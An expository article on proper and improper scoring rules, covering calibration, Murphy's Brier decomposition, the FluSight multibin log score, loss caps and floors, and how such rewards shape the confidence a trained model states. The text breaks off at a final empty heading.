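# How scoring rules distort stated confidence in forecasters and trained models

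## Scoring rules, honest reports and calibration

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a stated probability based on what then happened. Weather services use scoring rules to check their rain forecasts, forecasting tournaments use them to rank entrants, and machine-learning engineers use them to test and train models. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scoring rules serve both to measure how good a set of forecasts was and to encourage forecasters to think carefully and answer honestly. But a forecaster who knows the formula can work out which probability would give her the best expected score, and it may not be the one she believes.

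A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. A client asks her for a probability today and will pay her tomorrow night using a formula they have both seen. What probability should she report?

Her belief, written q, is the probability she actually holds, here 0.7. Her report, p, is the probability she states. There are ways to measure q without payment. *Heckerthoughts* (Heckerman, 2023) describes one that uses a wheel of fortune with part of its face shaded. The forecaster compares rain tomorrow with the wheel stopping on the shaded part, and adjusts the shading until the two seem equally likely. If she ends up with 70% of the wheel shaded, q is 0.7. Heckerman notes that most people cannot tell a belief of 0.601 from one of 0.599, so in practice q is slightly imprecise.

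A scoring rule S gives her the score S(p,1) if it rains and S(p,0) if it stays dry, and higher is better. She doesn't know which of these she will get, so she weights them by her belief:

expected score = q·S(p,1) + (1 − q)·S(p,0)

She can choose her report p but not her belief q. A rule is proper if, for every belief, reporting p = q maximizes her expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. It is improper if, for some belief, misreporting has a higher expected score, as happens when the client pays her the probability she gave to whatever occurred. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as I. J. Good in 1952. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses "proper" for what most statisticians call strictly proper.

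A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can let a forecaster exaggerate without lowering her expected payment. Suppose the client pays her $1 if her forecast falls on the right side of 50%, and nothing otherwise. If her belief is 70%, every report from 51% to 100% has the same expected payment, 70 cents. No report has a higher expected payment than the honest one, so the rule is proper, but she could expect the same payment for reporting 99%.

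### The Brier, log and spherical rules

The Brier score takes its name from Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. It is a loss, so lower is better, and the corresponding score is the loss with its sign reversed. A forecaster with belief q who reports p expects to lose

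q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The derivative of this with respect to p is 2(p − q), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The expected loss is therefore lowest, and the expected score highest, at p = q. The expected loss also equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from her own uncertainty about the weather, and her report cannot change it. The second term is the expected loss that misreporting adds.

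(Gneiting and Raftery, and Neyman too, add up the squared errors for every possible outcome. For a yes/no event this doubles every figure, and the loss runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. The incentives are the same, because multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves the best report where it was.)

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln p if it rains, ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), with derivative (q − p)/(p(1 − p)). The derivative is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the maximum is again at p = q. The log score differs most from the Brier score at the extremes. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets minus infinity. Neyman recommends the log score when the person asking cares about the difference between very low and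 extremely low probabilities. The log score is more sensitive to that difference. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who said 0.01% gets a log score 2.3 points lower than one who said 0.1%, but a Brier loss only about 0.002 higher.

The less common spherical score is p/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if it rains and (1 − p)/√(p² + (1 − p)²) if it doesn't. If we draw the report as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the belief as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q), the expected score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The forecaster can change only the angle, and the cosine is largest when the angle is zero, which again means p = q.

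For the forecaster who believes 70%, the expected losses are as follows, with the spherical loss taken as 1 minus the spherical score.

| Report | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.293 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.238 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.271 |

The expected penalty in every column is lowest at 70%, but the rules differ in how much they penalize the other reports. The Brier rule penalizes 50% and 90% equally because each is 20 points from her belief. Under the log rule, exaggerating to 90% adds 0.154 to the penalty for an honest report, while retreating to 50% adds only 0.082. The spherical rule penalizes retreating more than exaggerating.

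Small misreports also raise the expected loss very little. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 71% adds 0.0001 to the expected Brier loss. Strict propriety guarantees that the honest report is best, but its advantage over nearby reports is tiny, so a modest incentive from outside the rule could move the best report by a few points.

### One curve behind every proper rule

There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, and a single construction produces all of them. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general characterisation for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, others extended it, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in the 2007 version of their paper. The construction is usually called the Savage representation, after Leonard Savage's 1971 treatment of it.

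Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster whose belief is q. For the Brier rule, written so that higher scores are better, G(q) = −q(1 − q). This curve is a shallow bowl, 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle, so a forecaster who is sure of the outcome expects a better score than one who thinks it is a toss-up.

If the report is fixed at, say, 90% and the belief q varies, the expected score q·S(0.9,1) + (1 − q)·S(0.9,0) is a straight line in q. Under the Brier rule, it runs from −0.81 at q = 0 to −0.01 at q = 1. Every possible report has its own line. If the rule is proper, the honest report's line is the highest at each belief, so G is the upper edge of all these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex (it never bends downward), so G is convex. The line for a report of p meets G at q = p and never rises above it, so it is tangent to G.

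The construction also runs backwards. Draw any strictly convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1. To score a report p, draw the tangent at p and read off its height at the right-hand end, which is the score if it rains, and at the left-hand end, which is the score if it doesn't:

S(p,1) = G(p) + (1 − p)·G′(p)

S(p,0) = G(p) − p·G′(p)

The result is a strictly proper rule. Gneiting and Raftery also prove that every strictly proper rule arises in this way from some strictly convex curve, given a mild restriction on where scores may be infinite. If G has a corner, any line that touches it there from below can replace the tangent.

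The picture gives the price of a misreport directly. A forecaster with belief q who reports p gets the height of the tangent at q instead of the height of the curve, so she expects to lose

G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)·G′(p)

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier rule it is (q − p)². In the running example, at the point 0.7, the tangent drawn at 0.9 has height −0.25 and the curve has height −0.21, so the gap is the 0.04 in the table. For the log rule the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another.

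Neyman also interprets the gap as the average loss from an honest mistake. Suppose the forecaster believes and reports a 90% chance of rain, but it rains on only 70% of days like this one. She loses the same 0.04 per day on average, compared with someone who knew the right figure. A proper rule therefore penalizes both lies and honest errors, and the client, who sees only the reports and the weather, cannot tell from the score which one lowered her pay.

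### A bundle of yes/no decisions

*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) derives proper scoring rules from the decisions people make with forecasts.

Suppose someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day has a loss of t, and getting wet without it has a loss of 1 − t, with t between 0 and 1. If the chance of rain is q, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of (1 − q)t and leaving it at home has an expected loss of q(1 − t). Carrying it has the lower expected loss exactly when q is above t. This threshold is high for someone who hates carrying an umbrella and low for someone wearing a silk suit.

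Now let the forecaster's report make this decision for people with every possible threshold, and charge her for the mistakes, with a weight m(t) on the people at threshold t. If it rains, she pays 1 − t for everyone whose threshold was above her report, since they left their umbrellas at home. If it stays dry, she pays t for everyone whose threshold was below it. Her scores are

S(p,1) = S(1,1) − ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t)·m(t) dt

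S(p,0) = S(0,0) − ∫₀ᵖ t·m(t) dt

Schervish proved that, under mild conditions, every proper rule has this form for some choice of weights. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. If honesty is best at every belief t, then the derivative of the expected score with respect to the report must be zero at t, so t·S′(t,1) + (1 − t)·S′(t,0) = 0. Rearranging gives S′(t,1)/(1 − t) = −S′(t,0)/t. Calling the common value m(t) and integrating gives the formulas above. The weight m(t) is also the second derivative of the convex curve G, so the two representations are equivalent, and a proper rule has a lot of weight wherever its curve bends sharply.

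A report of 90% from someone who believes 70% leads to the right choice for everyone with a threshold below 70% or above 90%. For anyone with a threshold t between the two, it leads to the wrong choice, with an expected loss of t − 0.7. The Brier rule gives every threshold a weight of 2, and adding up the weighted losses gives 0.04 again. The log rule has weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 11 at 90% and about 101 at 99%. This is why, in the example, the log rule penalizes exaggerating confidence more than understating it. The spherical rule penalizes understating it more, because its weight is greatest in the middle, at about 2.8 at 50% against 1.3 at 90%. A rule with no weight on some range of thresholds is proper but not strictly proper. One example is the client's payment of $1 for a report on the right side of 50%, which in effect puts all the weight on that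 threshold.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the choice of proper rule depends on the decisions one expects to face. Someone who has no idea what the forecast will be used for might reasonably weight all thresholds alike, which gives the Brier rule. An engineer deciding whether to evacuate a valley below a dam cares about thresholds very close to zero and has reason to prefer something like the log rule. This approach works well when somebody will act on the forecast, but it offers less guidance for a quiz or a tournament, where nobody will.

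### Calibration, resolution and Murphy's decomposition

Propriety concerns the relation between a forecaster's reports and her beliefs. Other people can't observe her beliefs, so they check her reports against what happened. She is calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the claims come true, so that 70% of the claims she gives 70% are true. An honest forecaster can be badly calibrated because her beliefs may be inaccurate, and a forecaster who misreports her beliefs can be well calibrated if her changes happen to correct their errors.

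Calibration alone isn't worth much. If it rains on 40% of days, a person who says "40%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. What she lacks is resolution, the extent to which the outcome frequencies differ between the groups into which her forecasts sort the days. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the Brier score combines the two, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Then

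average Brier loss = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated in a group and the frequency of rain in that group, so despite its name, a high value means poor calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both averages weight the groups by size. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and it depends only on the weather.

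Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on seven of them. She gives a 20% chance on each of another ten days, and it rains on one. It rains on 8 of the 20 days, so the overall frequency is 0.4.

- Reliability: each group is off by 0.1, so the average squared gap is 0.01.
- Resolution: the group frequencies, 0.7 and 0.1, are each 0.3 away from 0.4, so the average squared gap is 0.09.
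- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The formula gives 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16. The 20 squared errors add up to 3.2, and 3.2/20 is also 0.16.

Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the reliability and resolution terms can be calculated as differences between average Brier scores, which makes them easier to interpret. If the forecaster had sorted the days the same way but said 70% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%, her average loss would have been 0.15, so miscalibration added 0.01 to her loss. Somebody who said 40% every day would have had an average loss of 0.24, so her ability to tell wet days from dry ones reduced the loss by 0.09. In this example, as is often the case, that ability affected the loss far more than miscalibration did.

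*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition of the Brier score to proper scores in general. It also proves that a forecaster who is better informed, in a precise sense, does better on the resolution term.

Researchers who study language models often report a simpler figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). The event being forecast is usually that the model's own answer is correct, and the forecast is the model's stated confidence, a probability it writes next to the answer. To compute the ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), take the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. The forecaster above has an ECE of 0.10 by this method.

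ECE measures calibration but not resolution. The person who said 40% every day has an ECE of zero, better than the forecaster's 0.10, but a much worse Brier loss. Errors within a bin can also cancel out. Suppose half the answers in the 70 to 80% bin come with 72% confidence and are right 90% of the time, and the other half come with 78% confidence and are right 60% of the time. Average confidence and accuracy are then both 75%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. A low ECE is a good sign only alongside a good result on a measure that also depends on resolution, such as the Brier score.

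### Learning from a score, and what the theorems assume

The forecaster in the example knows the formula and works out her best report. Reinforcement learning can lead a model to much the same report without any such calculation. The model is a policy, which means that it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. The training program samples some responses, a reward function scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes responses with above-average reward more likely and the rest less likely. (In GRPO, the average is over several responses to the same prompt.) Suppose the reward is the Brier loss on the stated confidence with its sign reversed, and the model gets a certain kind of question right 70% of the time. On these questions, the average loss is 0.21 for responses that state 70% and 0.25 for responses that state 90%, so over many updates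 the model tends to state 70%. The model's success rate takes the place of q, and the argument doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs. If the reward function were improper, the same updates would favour whichever number had the highest average reward, even if it differed from the success rate.

All of these results assume that the forecaster cares only about her score and that her report changes nothing else, including whether it rains and how much the client will pay for her next forecast. They also assume that she values every extra point equally, so only the expected score counts, and that she isn't trying to beat a rival. A forecaster who also rents out tents for weddings has another reason to report a 90% chance of rain, and even a proper scoring rule isn't designed to cancel that incentive.

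## Scoring rules that reward misreporting

The calculation that shows the Brier and log rules are proper also finds the best report under any other rule. For a fixed belief q, the best report p\* is the value of p that gives the highest expected score. If the expected score has a smooth peak, its derivative with respect to p is zero there. The endpoints also need checking, because the best report is 100% if the expected score rises across the whole range and 0% if it falls. The shift is p\* − q, and its sign gives the direction of the misreport. The gain is the expected score at p\* minus the expected score at q. Both are worth calculating because a large shift can come with a tiny gain.

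### The linear score and absolute error

Under the linear score, the client pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened: p dollars if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. This sounds fair, and it is improper. Her expected payment is

q·p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)·p

This is a straight line in p that slopes upwards whenever q is above 50%, so the best report for any such belief is 100%. With a belief of 70%, she earns 58 cents on average by reporting honestly and 70 cents by reporting 100%, about a fifth more. The gain from reporting 100% instead of q is (1 − q)(2q − 1), which peaks at 12.5 cents for a belief of 75%. It is only about 1 cent for a belief of 51% or 99%, although reporting 100% overstates the first belief by 49 points and the second by 1 point.

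Absolute error is the gap between the reported probability p and the outcome, which is 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't. It equals 1 minus the linear score, so the incentives are identical. The forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a loss of 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%. This happens because absolute error rewards reporting the median. That is sensible for a forecast of rainfall in millimetres, where the median is the amount that the actual rainfall is equally likely to be above or below. But when the outcome can only be 0 or 1, and 1 has a 70% chance, the median is 1, so she does best by reporting 100%.

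Absolute error raises the gap to the power 1 and the Brier score raises it to the power 2. For a general power k above 1, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

p\*/(1 − p\*) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/(k − 1))

The left-hand side is the odds of the best report, and q/(1 − q) is the odds of the belief. They are equal only when k is 2. For a belief of 70%:

| Power of the error | Best report | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss at best report | Gain |
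|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (absolute error) | 100% | 0.420 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| 1.5 | 84% | 0.291 | 0.276 | 0.015 |
| 1.9 | 72% | 0.2234 | 0.2230 | 0.0004 |
| 2 (Brier) | 70% | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.012 |

Powers below 2 favour exaggeration. Powers above 2 make large errors so expensive that the forecaster does better by retreating towards 50%.

By contrast, under the rule that pays $1 for a report on the right side of 50%, a forecaster who believes 70% expects the same payment whether they report 70% or 99%. A client who only wants to know whether rain is more likely than not should prefer this rule to the linear score, under which the forecaster expects to earn less by reporting 70% than 99%.

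With three or more outcomes, a linear score can reward a forecaster for putting 100% on a category she doesn't consider the most likely. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, discuss a score for the seasonal forecasts of the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which give probabilities for three categories that have been equally common in the past. The score assigns points to each pair of forecast and observed categories, then averages them using the stated probabilities as weights. The forecaster's expected score is therefore an average of the categories' expected points, and she does best to put 100% on the category with the most. If she believes the probabilities are 5%, 65% and 30%, she should choose the third category, because a correct forecast earns 8/9 of a point in either outer category but only 2/9 in the middle one. Putting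 100% on the third category has an expected score of 0.156, compared with 0.106 for putting 100% on the middle one and 0.102 for reporting her actual beliefs.

### Credit for near misses in the FluSight competitions

Careful design can also produce an improper rule. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run FluSight, a competition in which research teams forecast the influenza season week by week. In the 2010s, the teams forecast the share of outpatient visits due to influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead, the week the season would start, and the timing and height of its peak. For each target, a team spread its probability over bins. The bins were single weeks for the timing targets and, from 2016/17, steps of 0.1 percentage points for the illness figures.

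The CDC scored these forecasts with a multibin log score, which is the natural logarithm of the total probability a team gave to the observed bin and its neighbours. The window extended one week either side for timing and five bins, or half a percentage point, either side for illness. A team with 20% of its probability inside the window scored ln 0.2, or −1.6, as Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers designed the score in consultation with the participants and chose a margin of error too small to have much effect on policymakers' decisions.

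*An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2021) works out what a team should submit to get the best expected score. Its four examples concern the peak week.

| Belief | Best forecast | Expected score if honest | Expected score of best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each on weeks 3, 4 and 5 | 100% on week 4 | −0.270 | 0 |
| 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 on weeks 2 to 6 | 25%, 50%, 25% on weeks 3 to 5 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
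| 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 on weeks 2 to 6 | 50% on week 3, 50% on week 5 | −0.637 | −0.462 |
| 60%, 20%, 12.5%, 5%, 2.5% on weeks 2 to 6 | 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the third example, the best-scoring forecast gives no probability to week 4, which the forecaster considers most likely. In the fourth, she thinks week 2 has a 60% chance but scores best by claiming to be almost sure of week 3.

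This happens because adding up neighbouring bins blurs the forecast. Averaging the probabilities over each bin's window gives a blurred forecast whose ordinary log score equals the multibin score, apart from a constant. The ordinary log score is proper, so the best blurred forecast is the one that matches the forecaster's belief. To produce that match, she has to submit a forecast sharper than her belief. In the second example, averaging 25%, 50% and 25% over three-week windows gives back her original five probabilities exactly. In the fourth, no forecast blurs into her belief exactly, so Bracher found the closest one numerically.

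He then applied the same optimization to real forecasts, submitted at the national level by a Los Alamos National Laboratory team in 2016/17. The average score improved on all seven targets, by between 0.03 and 0.11. The biggest gain was for illness one week ahead, from −0.30 to −0.19, so the typical probability inside the window (the geometric mean) rose from about 74% to about 83%. The optimized illness forecasts were rows of spikes with gaps between them, and Bracher doubts that public health experts could have used them. Because the scores are based on actual outcomes, they depend on the quality of the team's forecasts as well as on the rule. If the original forecasts had been overconfident, sharpening them could have made the scores worse. The gain can therefore occur with real forecasts as well as invented examples, but its usual size can't be estimated from one team's national forecasts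 for one season.

Bracher strongly doubts that any team exploited the multibin score on purpose. Brooks and colleagues, whose system the CDC ranked most accurate of fourteen in 2015/16, knew that the single-bin log score was proper. They used it to weight the models in their ensemble and for most of their internal evaluation, even though the CDC evaluated forecasts that season by the multibin score alone. Bracher worries instead that teams could exploit the multibin score by accident. Forecasters often tune a model by trying many settings on past seasons and keeping whichever scores best. If they tune on the multibin score, they can end up selecting forecasts that are too sharp.

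Bracher first published his criticism as a letter in 2019, and a group led by Nicholas Reich replied. Turtle and colleagues report that because of this exchange, the CDC began giving credit only for the observed bin, starting with the 2019–20 season. The new score still had a floor at −10, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* points out that such a floor makes a log score improper. The floor affects only probabilities below about 1 in 22,000. By the 2021–22 season the target had become hospital admissions, and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* uses the weighted interval score, a proper rule for forecasts stated as ranges.

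### Two meanings of hedging

Meteorologists say a forecaster is hedging when she issues a forecast that differs from her belief in order to raise her expected score. In everyday English, hedging means being cautious or vague, but the meteorological term also covers exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 70% but reports 100% to score better under the linear score is hedging.

Taggart and Loveday point out that some meteorologists now use "hedging" in a newer sense. In this sense, a score is open to hedging if someone could improve the average score after the event by systematically relabelling the forecasts, for instance by changing every "light rain" to "heavy rain". Hedging in the older sense happens before the forecast goes out and depends on what the forecaster believes, whereas relabelling requires only the record of forecasts and outcomes.

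The Brier score is proper, so it gives forecasters no reason to depart from their beliefs beforehand. Relabelling forecasts after the outcomes are known can still improve the score. The forecaster who said 80% and 20% on twenty days would have cut her average Brier loss from 0.16 to 0.15 if someone had relabelled those forecasts 70% and 10%. That gain was available because her beliefs were inaccurate, and it is not evidence of whether she reported them honestly.

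The opposite case is SEEPS (Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space), a score for rainfall forecasts that weather services and developers of machine-learning weather models use. SEEPS is equitable, meaning that every constant forecast has the same expected score when the weather follows its long-run frequencies. Forecasting "dry" every day in a desert therefore scores no better on average than forecasting heavy rain every day. The Brier score isn't equitable. Where it rains on 10% of days, forecasting "10%" every day gives an average loss of 0.09, while forecasting "50%" every day gives 0.25.

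The consequences are easiest to see with two categories, rain and dry. Let b be the long-run frequency of rain. An equitable score can charge 1 − b for failing to forecast rain that comes and b for forecasting rain that doesn't, because then saying "rain" every day and saying "dry" every day both lose b(1 − b) on average. These are the losses of the umbrella decision with a threshold of b, so a forecaster should say "rain" whenever her belief q is above b. Where it rains on 10% of days, a 15% chance is enough. Where it rains on 90% of days, an 85% chance calls for "dry". (If she states a probability instead, and the score checks only whether it is above b, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. In the drier place every report above 10% has the same expected score.)

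SEEPS sorts rainfall into three categories: dry, light and heavy. Taggart and Loveday consider a forecaster who gives them probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%. To get the best expected score, she should forecast "dry" in a wet climate where 30% of days are dry, "light" where 50% are, and "heavy" where 80% are, even though she thinks heavy rain is the least likely category. A weather model can therefore improve its SEEPS score by producing too much rain in dry regions and too little in wet ones.

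However, SEEPS is hard to improve by relabelling forecasts. Changing some "dry" forecasts to "light" can improve the average score only if dry weather followed the "dry" forecasts less often than it occurs in general. Some meteorologists have concluded from such results that SEEPS discourages hedging. Taggart and Loveday reply that the older meaning of "hedging" hardly applies to a forecast that names a single category, since the forecaster cannot state her 40%, 50% and 10%, and the score determines which category she should name. They recommend dropping the word and describing the best forecast under each score, which is clearer, particularly now that the word has two meanings.

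### Direction and strength

p\* shows the direction of an incentive, but whether anyone follows it depends partly on the size of the gain. Absolute error and error raised to the power 1.9 both favour exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster doesn't do the algebra but compares how the honest report and the best report would have scored each day. Her belief is an accurate 70% every day, and the days are independent. Under absolute error, she needs about 21 days before the expected advantage of the best report is two standard errors above zero. With the power 1.9, she needs about 10,000 days, or 28 years, because the expected gain of 0.0004 a day is so small compared with the daily variation.

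Even a large shift in the reported probability can bring a gain that is hard to notice. Under the linear score, a forecaster who believes 51% should report 100%, but she too would need about 10,000 days to notice the benefit, because the change gains her a cent on average and raises or lowers each day's result by 49 cents. A forecaster who can do the algebra doesn't have to wait, though a gain as small as 0.0004 points gives her little reason to bother. Automated tuning can compare thousands of past forecasts in an afternoon without doing the algebra, and could plausibly detect gains as large as those Bracher found.

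## Limits on how much a wrong forecast can cost

A proper rule can become improper when someone limits the loss from a single forecast. One reason to set a limit is that, under the log rule, a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no number of good forecasts afterwards can raise the forecaster's average. Another reason arises when scores determine payments. Decision Science News (2009), a blog that explains how to pay participants in an experiment by scoring rule, suggests paying little to people who gave a low probability to what happened, or even fining them. Few people would volunteer for an experiment that could leave them owing money, so in practice the worst payment is usually zero.

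Training a model also requires finite rewards. In GRPO, a single reward of minus infinity would make the average of its group infinite too. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, who use a different training method, clip a model's stated confidence before taking its logarithm, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

The client can limit the loss by clipping the report before scoring it, capping the loss regardless of the report, or choosing a bounded rule such as Brier. Of these, only capping the loss gives the forecaster a reason to misreport.

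### Clipping the report

Suppose the client raises any report below 1% to 1%, lowers any report above 99% to 99%, and then applies the log rule. The worst possible score is then ln 0.01, or about −4.6. A forecaster who believes there is a 0.2% chance of rain gets the same score for reporting 0%, 0.2% or 1%, because the client treats all three as 1%. She expects a lower score if she reports 2%, which is further from her belief. Her honest report therefore ties for best, and the rule is still proper, though no longer strictly proper.

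Schervish built proper rules from the umbrella decisions of people with different thresholds, and clipping removes all the weight from those with thresholds below 1% or above 99%. The forecaster has no incentive to lie about a very small probability, but she has no incentive to work it out either, so the client can't expect her to find out whether the chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 50,000.

Some clients reject reports outside the range instead of adjusting them. The incentive is the same, except that a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.2% cannot report it. Her best permitted report is 1%, the closest to her belief.

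### Capping the Brier loss

The Brier loss never exceeds 1, so it doesn't need a cap, but a client can impose one without meaning to. Suppose the client promises to pay 64 cents minus the Brier loss in dollars, or nothing if that is negative. The forecaster then gets nothing for any loss of 0.64 or more, which caps her effective loss at 0.64.

If she reports more than an 80% chance of rain and it stays dry, her Brier loss would exceed 0.64, so it is capped at 0.64. Raising her report further above 80% therefore doesn't increase her loss on dry days, but it still reduces her loss on wet ones.

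The general case works the same way. Let the cap be C, above one half, and let her belief q be above 50%. Reports between 50% and √C never reach the cap, so the best of these is the honest one, with an expected loss of q(1 − q). (If q is itself above √C, the best of them is √C.) For reports above √C, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)·C

This expected loss keeps falling until p = 1, where it equals (1 − q)·C. Reporting 100% gives a lower expected loss than reporting q when (1 − q)·C is less than q(1 − q), which means when q is greater than C. Reporting 100% is also best when q is above √C, because the expected loss then falls continuously as the report rises from 50% to 100%. So a forecaster does best to report 100% if q is above C and, by symmetry, 0% if q is below 1 − C. Honest reporting is best only for beliefs between 1 − C and C. If C is below one half, there are no such beliefs,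 and even a forecaster who thinks rain is a toss-up does best to report 0% or 100%.

With a cap of 0.64:

| Belief | Expected loss if honest | Expected loss at 100% | Gain from claiming certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.240 | 0.256 | none |
| 65% | 0.2275 | 0.224 | 0.0035 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.018 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| 90% | 0.073 | 0.064 | 0.009 |

Under the client's terms, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects to earn 43 cents by reporting 70% and 44.8 cents by claiming certainty. The gain from claiming certainty is largest at a belief of √C, where C is the cap on the loss. Here C is 0.64, so the gain peaks at a belief of 80%, where it is a fifth of the expected loss from reporting honestly. Lower caps reward exaggeration across a wider range of beliefs and by larger amounts. The largest gain is about 0.061 with a cap of 0.5 and 0.009 with a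 cap of 0.81.

The best report jumps from 64% to 100% as a forecaster's belief rises from 64% to 65%. For a belief of 70%, the expected loss rises from 0.21 at the honest report to 0.22 at a report of 80%, then falls, dropping below 0.21 only for reports above about 84%. A forecaster who experiments with small changes to her reports would therefore conclude that honesty is best. If she tried reporting 100% instead, she would need about 150 independent forecasts before the expected advantage was two standard errors above zero, far fewer than the 10,000 needed in some of the earlier examples.

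The client loses a lot of information, because a report of 100% could now come from a belief of 65% or of 99%. The client can fix this by paying $1 minus the Brier loss, which is never negative. If that is too expensive, the client can pay 64% of that amount. The most anyone can earn is still 64 cents, the rule is proper again, and an honest forecaster with a belief of 70% expects about 51 cents. This shrinks every difference in pay between a better and a worse report by 36%, but it is much better than cutting off the lower end of the score.

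### A floor inside the logarithm

Neither fix works for the log score, because no fixed sum covers an infinite loss and shrinking an infinite loss leaves it infinite. A common remedy is to put a floor d on the probability inside the logarithm. If the forecaster gave what happened a probability below d, the client uses d instead. This caps the loss, at 4.6 for a floor of 1%.

A 1% floor inside the logarithm gives almost the same scores as clipping the report to between 1% and 99%, but the two differ when a forecaster reports a 0% chance of rain and it stays dry. With clipping, the client treats her report as 1% and she scores ln 0.99, or −0.01. With the floor, she scores ln 1, or 0, which is full credit for certainty. If it rains, she still receives only the penalty for a 1% report.

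For any report below d, her expected score is q ln d + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0, where it equals q ln d. If q is at least d, honesty earns q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). Reporting zero is therefore better when

ln(q/d) < −(1 − q)·ln(1 − q)/q

For small beliefs the right-hand side is close to 1, so the condition is roughly that q is less than e times d, where e is about 2.7. With a floor of 1%, the exact threshold is 2.68%. A forecaster who believes 2% does best to report 0%:

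| Report | Expected score, report clipped to 1–99% | Expected score, floor of 1% inside the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.102 | −0.092 |
| 1% | −0.102 | −0.102 |
| 2% (honest) | −0.098 | −0.098 |
| 3% | −0.100 | −0.100 |

Reporting 0% instead of 2% lowers her penalty by 0.02 on the 98% of days when it stays dry and raises it by 0.69 on the other 2%, so her average penalty falls. Similarly, she reports 100% when she believes the chance of rain is above about 97.3%.

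The gain from reporting 0% is small. It never exceeds roughly the floor d, so a 1% floor offers at most about 0.01. At that floor, a forecaster whose belief is 2% gains 0.006 per forecast and would need about 1,100 forecasts to notice the advantage. The distortion may still matter to a client, such as an engineer responsible for a dam, who sees "impossible" where the forecaster believes the chance is 1 in 50.

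The floor of −10 in the FluSight scores is of this kind. It corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, but teams had an incentive to report zero for any outcome they believed had a probability below about 1 in 8,100, which is 2.7 times as large. As CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* states the rule, only a forecast of zero gets the −10. A team that gave an outcome a probability of 1 in a million would score −13.8 if the outcome occurred, which is worse than if it had reported zero. These probabilities are so small that teams had little to gain from reporting zero.

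Even clipping can go wrong when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes that three candidates have chances of 2%, 49% and 49%, and the client raises any probability below 1% to 1% without lowering the others. If she reports 0%, 50% and 50%, she gains the same 0.006 as before, because the 2% she took from the first candidate improves her score whenever one of the others wins. To keep the rule proper, the client must either require probabilities that are all at least 1% and add up to 100%, or convert her report into the best-scoring forecast that meets those conditions. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ALPHABET* that the log reward they tested for training a forecasting model is not exactly proper once it has a floor.

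### The truncated logarithmic rule

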